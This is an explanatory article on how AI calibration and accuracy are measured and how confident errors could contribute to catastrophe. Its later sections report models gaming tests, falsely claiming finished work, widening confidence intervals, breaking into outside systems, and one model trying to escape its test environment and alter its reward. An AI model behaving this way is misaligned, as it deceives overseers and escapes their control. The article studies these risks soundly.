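# Calibration and Factual Accuracy of Advanced AI and Their Bearing on Catastrophic Risk

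## What calibration and factual accuracy mean, and how they are measured

An AI system's factual accuracy is the share of its claims or answers that are true. Its calibration is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, if a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Researchers disagree about whether poor accuracy or poor calibration in very capable systems could contribute to a catastrophe. The answer depends a good deal on which property one measures, because the usual scores can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

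Suppose two systems each read 100 chest X-rays and get 90 right. One reports 90% confidence on every scan. The other reports 99% on 80 scans, of which it gets 79 right, and 55% on the other 20, of which it gets 11 right. If a radiologist has time to re-read 20 scans, with the second system she can choose the 20 marked 55% and find nine of the ten errors, while with the first she has to choose at random and finds two on average. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) make the same case for self-driving cars in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If the network that detects obstacles is unsure, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

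Both X-ray systems are well calibrated. The second is better at discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A third system that claimed 99% on every scan and got 90 right would be overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was higher than its rate of right answers. A system with a usable confidence figure can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act because its confidence is too low.

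### Scoring ten answers

Suppose that an AI system answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. These are invented figures.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 37 points |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 0% | 20 points |

The system gets half of its answers right at an average confidence of 63%, so it is overconfident by 13 points.

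One common way to score such a record comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each. At 70%, the right answer contributes 0.09 and the two wrong ones contribute 0.49 each. The three wrong answers at 20% contribute 0.04 each. The total is 1.23, and dividing it by the 10 answers gives a score of 0.123, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

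The squaring is what removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and that is lowest when q equals p. Exaggeration costs points on average, and so does false modesty. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19.)

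Expected calibration error looks at calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |share right in bin k − average confidence in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. Guo and colleagues apply this to a classifier's confidence in its chosen answer, while *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives the form for events that either happen or do not. "This answer is right" is such an event, so for the ten answers the two forms coincide. With ten bins of equal width, each row of the table has a bin to itself, and the error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 0.21.

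Suppose another system gets half of such questions right and attaches the base rate, 50%, to every answer. Its expected calibration error is exactly zero, better than the previous system's 0.21, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this weakness, giving the constant system 0.25 and the previous one 0.123. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally near the extremes.

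The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 23 pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. The constant system ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as chance.

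In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several confidence signals from small open models on 842 questions. After a standard rescaling, the models' stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a signal based on agreement between repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the base rate. The agreement signal was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong, and it had the better Brier score.

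Calibration's value to a user becomes clear when wrong answers are penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to answer and when to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and an abstention earns nothing, then answering at confidence c earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average. This is positive only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 67% for a penalty of 2 points and 99% for a penalty of 99.

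With a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer, the system gives only the answers in which it has 90% or 70% confidence. It gets five right and two wrong, for a score of 1. If it had assigned the 70% answers their actual accuracy of 33%, it would have given only the four 90% answers and scored 4. The system that assigns 50% confidence to all ten answers abstains every time and scores 0.

### Reading a model's confidence

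Each answer discussed so far came with a numerical confidence level. Language models, the text-producing systems behind today's AI assistants, have no single measure of confidence, and researchers obtain one in at least four ways.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and on a multiple-choice question the probability of the token "B" serves as its confidence in answer B. Measuring confidence is harder with free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability is split among these wordings, so a low probability for any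 one of them need not mean low confidence that the answer is Paris.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it, either as a percentage or as a label such as "fairly confident". This works even when the developer hides the token probabilities, but the answer is itself generated text and changes with the phrasing of the request. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five labels, the two sets of replies barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Stated confidence also tends to be high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that it averaged 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions.

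A third method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. If seven samples out of ten amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector that scores how much the samples vary in meaning. The detector catches answers that change from one run to the next, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Such errors are not rare. In a small test with 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

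Finally, researchers can offer the model a bet and observe what it does. Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100. The models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions where their own stated confidence called for it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. These models' choices did roughly match their own estimates of success, but the choices were poor because the estimates were too high. The two findings can both hold because the set-ups differed. Barkan and colleagues kept the possible gain and loss equal and showed the models how earlier contracts had turned out, whereas Wang and colleagues varied a penalty written into the prompt.

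The four readings can disagree because they measure different things: the probability of a wording, a statement about confidence, the stability of an answer, and a policy for acting. The clearest evidence that a stated percentage may not be mainly an estimate of being right comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then later saw their answer again and chose whether to keep it or reply "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two tests of stated confidence. One compares it with how often the model is right, the other with the model's internal uncertainty,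 and a model can pass either test and fail the other.

Studies disagree about which confidence signal works best. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between samples best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.95 against 0.78 for agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared signals on 50 hard science questions and found none reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain. These studies are small, but they suggest that any calibration figure depends on how the model's confidence is measured as well as on the model.

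### Errors that look alike from outside

An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions over many steps, might be running a chemical plant and report that a valve is shut when it is open. At least four different faults could cause this error.

An AI agent that makes a false statement may hold a false belief, perhaps because a sensor has failed, or it may be lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth, and a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made so that someone will accept it. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so the paper counts as a belief any answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything, less honest.

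Honesty is also distinct from calibration. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. By that standard, an agent that believes there is a 51% chance that a valve is shut is honest if it simply reports that the valve is shut, even though it omits what the operator most needs to know, which is how uncertain the agent is.

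The third possibility is a bad goal. The agent knows the valve is open but leaves it open because its training rewarded output over safety. The false report may then be a lie that serves this goal, but the underlying problem is the goal, which better information about the plant would not fix. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Friedl and colleagues distinguish this from a lack of capability, stressing that such a system can be fully capable in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal there.

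The report may instead be a random slip, in which case the same agent would give the correct answer if asked again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate slips from consistent errors by running a model many times on one task and splitting its total error into a part that recurs (bias) and a part that varies from run to run (variance). They suggest that failures from variance would resemble industrial accidents, while failures from bias would look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The method identifies slips but is weaker at identifying goals, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it as consistently as a model that gains from the error.

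A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. People use the word for both consistent misconceptions and one-off inventions. Farquhar and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for the inventions, and argue that grouping the different mechanisms together is unhelpful.

### Catastrophe, and four views of it

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or of people permanently losing control over their future. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would qualify, and so would a permanent transfer of power to AI systems, even if nobody died at first. If the open valve killed forty people, that would be a disaster but not a catastrophe in this sense. The harm can have any cause, including an accident, a misaligned system or a person using AI as a weapon.

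Four views of how factual error and poor calibration affect catastrophic risk have serious defenders. The first is that a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by being confidently wrong, even if no one intended harm. The second is that the main danger comes from AI systems that do safety research, because their unnoticed errors could lead people to trust a dangerous successor. The third, more hopeful view is that calibration is a safeguard, because a powerful AI that accurately judged its own uncertainty would avoid actions that might be disastrous. The fourth is that factual error is largely a temporary problem, because a capable enough AI will correct its own beliefs, and that the remaining danger lies in its goals.

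## The view that a confident mistake can itself cause a catastrophe

Defenders of the first view hold that an AI system could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal its developers would approve of. It would only need to have a false belief, be confident enough to act on it, and act before anyone could intervene. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, warns in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that a single hallucination in a military operation could lead to escalation or even nuclear conflict. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, considers the worst case to be an AI system that warns leaders of an attack that isn't happening.

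Such a system would have no hidden goal for its developers to discover. They could test it for deception and power-seeking, find neither, and put it in charge of something important while it still holds its false belief. Giving AI systems good goals would not remove the problem, since a system that aims to protect a country may still act on a false report that the country is under attack.

### How an error grows

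Most false beliefs do little harm, because somebody notices them or nothing important depends on them. Five conditions could make a false belief far more dangerous: authority to act on it, fast action, the same error in other copies of the AI, irreversible effects, and the lack of a second check.

Suppose that copies of one model run a continent's electricity grids, and a software update causes them to misread a normal signal as a dangerous surge. If the copies can only advise an engineer, the engineer may catch the mistake. If they have the authority to disconnect power stations and do so within seconds, the blackout begins before the engineer has read the first alert. Neighbouring grids would normally send power, but the copies running them have misread the signal too. If the shutdown damages large transformers, which can take months or years to replace, discovering the mistake will not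 restore power. If the only monitor is another copy of the same model, it will probably approve the shutdown.

Shared errors matter so much because asking several systems, the usual remedy for mistakes, does not catch them. If five copies each get a decision wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If the copies always make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain.

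The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, supports parts of this account. It warns that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own, that errors can spread from one agent to another, and that agents built on the same model may fail together. It adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

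### A warning that is probably false

Nuclear early warning is the standard example of the danger, because leaders would have only minutes to decide and could not take back a launch. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. One day the alarm sounds. Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with how likely an attack was beforehand, gives the probability that the attack is real:

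P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. When an alarm sounds, a well-calibrated system would therefore report about a 1% chance of an attack. A system that reports 99% has mistaken the chance of an alarm if there is an attack for the chance of an attack if there is an alarm.

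Developers could build this confusion into the system without noticing. If they trained and tested it on simulated days, half of which included an attack, 99.9% of its alarms in the simulation would be correct. Very high confidence in an alarm would be justified there, but badly wrong in real use, where attacks are much rarer.

The answer also depends on the political situation and on what other evidence there is:

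| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary day | 1% |
| Alarms from two such systems with independent errors | 91% |
| Alarms from two such systems that always make the same errors | 1% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

A second system greatly helps, but only if its errors are independent of the first system's. An AI system that combined both alarms and wrongly assumed they were independent would report 91% confidence when the correct figure was 1%. Better sensors also help, but for a single alarm on an ordinary day to justify 99% confidence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in ten million days (about 27,000 years), which is too low for anyone to confirm by watching the system work.

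### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Something close to this happened on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack up the chain of command at once, but he reported a malfunction.

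Petrov had two reasons to doubt the warning that its confidence level didn't reflect. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). His expectation of a large strike can outweigh even a serious crisis. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show only a few, the table's 50% chance that the attack is real drops back to about 1%.

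It is harder to say how close the world came to nuclear war. The Irregular Warfare Center thinks retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed the alert on, but that is a guess about what officers and leaders would have done, since they never had to decide. Petrov later said that nobody would have contradicted the report. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a machine's confidence can be high when the evidence for an attack is weak, though Oko was not AI in the modern sense.

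### Where AI enters nuclear decisions today

Nuclear command has long used automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning systems that use fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. Newer tools combine more data. For example, the joint US and Canadian air defence command uses a tool called Pathfinder to merge data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. The US military also plans to link nuclear command to a wider network in which AI analyses incoming information for commanders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

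Language models may be used in higher-level decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers are already building applications to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose between courses of action. Earlier studies had found that such models tended to recommend escalation. The paper tested two simple changes that a non-technical user can make when working with the model, and both substantially reduced this tendency, so at least part of the danger depends on how people use the models.

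None of this gives an AI system authority to launch. Mishra and Reiner quote a 2025 commitment by US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states have policies requiring human authorization. This removes the first of the five conditions, although a person with ten minutes and a screen showing 99% may not be an effective check.

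AI could also make false alarms less dangerous. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. A system that had shown Petrov the 1% figure and the reasons for it would have supported his judgement.

Military planners, however, sometimes accept a higher risk of false alarms for the sake of speed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) found that American doctrine for warning forces in a particular region accepts some possible false warnings to gain more time to alert them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that the Chinese military's wish to react faster and to merge data from many sensors weakens the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Merging the data can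 turn two independent checks into one, which in the table above is the difference between 91% and 1%.

### The Hot Mess study

The nuclear case shows that a confident mistake could be disastrous, but it does not show that capable AI systems tend to fail by accident. The main experimental evidence on that question comes from Hägele and colleagues, who split a model's error into recurring bias and run-to-run variance. They call the share that comes from variance incoherence:

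Incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested several models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family), generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and repairs to real software, which they scored by running automatic tests on the code. They also asked the models how they would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function.

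In all of these settings, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions draw out longer reasoning, so the researchers tested whether difficulty alone explained the pattern by comparing long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more consistent in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs.

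The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes a small survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

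Hägele and colleagues forecast that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They make an exception for systems that developers mistakenly train toward the wrong goal, where they expect systematic error (bias) to dominate as models improve.

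Critics objected to both the measure and the forecast. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model that rarely fails can also score as highly incoherent. For a single software test, incoherence equals the share of runs that pass, so a model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, while one that passes once in ten scores 0.1.

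The post also argues that the paper's summary overemphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had indeed overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across runs. Another defended the finding on longer reasoning as extremely robust, and the comparison of runs on the same question supports this. The forecast about much more capable systems has weaker support, because it extrapolates from 2025 models doing tasks with a clear right answer to systems that may work for days on open-ended projects.

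Another difficulty for the view that confident mistakes are dangerous is that variance is different from miscalibration. A model that gives a different answer on every run may be perfectly calibrated if it states a suitably low confidence. A warning system that doesn't account for how rare attacks are will report 99% every time, so its error is pure bias. Hägele and colleagues therefore offer evidence for accidents in general, but much less for the accident in which many copies act on one false belief.

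Random errors are also easier to remove. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging fails when an agent takes actions it cannot undo. For example, an operator can average 32 recommendations about whether to open a valve, but only before opening it. Random errors should therefore be less dangerous than shared misconceptions when there is time to ask again before acting.

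### How official documents class unreliability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". It places hallucination in the first group, where the harms described include injury, psychological harm, financial loss and legal liability. It discusses human extinction in the second, and says that such scenarios require a system that tends to use its abilities harmfully. A catastrophe caused by an honest mistake fits neither group well, because it would begin as a reliability failure but do harm on the scale discussed under loss of control. The report does warn that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical uses need.

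The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes a similar division. This voluntary code helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI ("GPAI") comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the tendency to hallucinate and unreliable performance as possible sources of "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from such models. Neither is among the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

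Large accidents can still fall under the code. The first of the four risks covers accidents as well as attacks, and companies following the code must also consider major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure when they look for other risks. The code lists speed, chain reactions and irreversible harm among the features that can make a risk systemic, and these are close to the conditions in the grid example.

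The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may leave a gap, however, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting call this requirement the core of the definition, in a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. A company might argue that any model could misread a warning signal, so the error falls outside the definition. A regulator could answer that only the most capable models will ever be given enough authority for the error to matter.

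### Whether people would catch the error first

The most common reply to this view is that people notice accidents and correct their causes long before a catastrophe occurs. There is a good deal to support this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems generally became more reliable over the previous year, even as companies used them more. In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. According to an expert quoted in The Western Journal, an analyst had apparently used an ordinary chatbot to help write the report. Even if US forces had boarded the ship, several more things would have had to go wrong before the boarding led to nuclear war.

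The reply is weaker as a forecast, because the safeguards it relies on may not last. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* observes that present systems usually have limited powers and that people check their work, especially where mistakes would do more harm. The group, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, expects future systems to run on their own at a massive scale because that will be very productive. It is concerned with misaligned AI, but the same change would also make it easier for honest mistakes to grow.

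When accidents are rare, people also have few chances to learn from them. Operators would soon learn to distrust a warning system that gave a false alarm every 1,000 days. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, or one every 27 years, an officer could serve a whole career without seeing one. Yet an alarm on an ordinary day would still be false about nine times in ten.

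## The view that unnoticed errors in AI safety research are the main danger

Defenders of the second view worry most that researchers will conclude that a new AI system is safe when it isn't. AI companies hope that AI agents will take over much of the research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly overconfident safety assessment, even if none of the agents means any harm. A company would then deploy a misaligned system because the company's own evidence suggested that the system was safe.

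All four researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The handover they describe has already begun for AI research in general. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR based this on test scores and attributed most of the increase to help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

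### From one generation to the next

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent works with human researchers on how to align the next one. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, in this case an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

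At first the agents mostly run experiments, while people choose the questions and combine the results. Later the agents propose new lines of research, invent the measures of success and write the assessments. By then the human researchers resemble a funding body that reads reports on the projects it funds.

Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens to this plan if the research looks good but is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed.

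Even a small risk of wrongly clearing a misaligned agent grows over several generations. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of this mistake, the chance of making it at least once in ten assessments would be about 26%. A single mistake could compromise later assessments, since the misaligned agent would help assess the next agent.

### Work that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Others call for judgement, which can be reliable even when the rules are hard to write down, as when people recognise a bus in a photograph. The paper is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, though they had no good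 evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up.

Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake, and nobody died in the meantime. Safety researchers can't count on that, because they cannot give a possibly dangerous agent the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on small models that they have deliberately misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much these reveal about the agent itself.

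Even simple tests can measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis who needed support. People can spot that flaw with a minute's thought, but it is much harder to tell whether a test of honesty will still measure honesty in a system more capable than the test's designers.

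### Errors inside a single study

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, mainly because of how developers train the agents. If training rewards work that reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keep making the ones that reviewers miss.

Review alone has some of this effect. Suppose a batch of AI-written studies contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. That leaves 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' verdicts would shift the balance further towards subtle errors. Christiano (2026), who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, describes a similar effect in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. When developers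 penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. People may be unable to find other errors, because a safety solution for very advanced AI could rest on arguments that no human can follow. Agents also produce research quickly, so reviewers will be pressed to hurry. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later study that tries to improve safety by that measure inherits the flaw.

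An AI-run safety check at Anthropic recently missed an important incident. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

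Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is only modest reassurance, because a scan that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. The case also shows people correcting an AI's oversight within weeks, which they could do because whether Claude had internet access was a question with a definite answer. It is much harder to find out whether a model is scheming.

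### What agents claim about their own work

Today's agents often overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In 29% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished an impossible task.

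Both models date from spring 2026, and both companies have since released newer ones. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary work, because an impossible task cannot be completed honestly. But some alignment problems may have no solution, or none that the agent can find, and nobody will have identified those in advance.

Agents also cheat on tasks that they could do honestly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a study of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In one example, an agent widened a confidence interval to make a result look plausible. A reader who relied on that interval would have been misled about how uncertain the result was.

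This behaviour is dishonest, but it isn't scheming as the paper defines it, because an agent can cheat on a task without a hidden long-term objective. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that cheating and scheming may be harder to separate in practice. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company found faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning environments. Researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its test environment, attack outside systems and change its own reward. Flawed supervision may therefore produce dangerous agents as well as agents whose research is wrong, and the paper's case of harmless but mistaken agents may be rarer than it assumes.

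### How sound studies add up to a bad assessment

An overall safety assessment can be badly overconfident even if every study behind it is well calibrated. Suppose five studies each conclude that a new agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But if all five rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all mislead if it is, that chance is at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high.

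The next table shows this for different numbers of studies. In the last column, even when the assumption is true, each study has about a 5.3% chance of misleading for reasons specific to that study, which keeps its total chance of misleading at 10%.

| Number of studies | Chance that all mislead, if independent | Chance that all mislead, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
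| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, since each has the 10% chance of misleading that it states. More studies of the same sort add little, just as extra warning systems add little if they all make the same errors.

An assessor who knew about the assumption could report the 5%. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with assumptions that nobody has noticed. They imagine ten papers that all take for granted the "persona selection model", the theory that a trained AI acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

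Human research has this problem too, because researchers share methods and biases. AI agents add to it because they share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), training data and the quirks of the rewards used to train them. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but an assessor would miss others even after comparing every pair of studies. For example, if someone tosses two coins and then sets a third to heads if they match and tails if they don't, any two of the three coins are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

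The links can also change suddenly. For instance, a new agent might learn to steer its own training, which would simultaneously invalidate every paper that assumed this was impossible.

Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have tools such as diagrams that map which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these help only with links that somebody has thought of. An agent could instead pick out a few key studies for people to examine closely. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

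### Which research people can check

How worrying this is depends on how much safety research people can evaluate well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Some research is easy to judge because it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary science takes more judgement because researchers have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record here is fairly strong. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, can't be tested this way, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and they continue to disagree.

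Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research similar to ordinary science and is cautiously optimistic about automating it. AI agents would be very useful even if they only matched the best human experts. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate research done by AI, because the difficulty of evaluating it holds back AI in fields such as medicine too. Agents that were good at experiments could also run many experiments to test ways of checking conceptual work.

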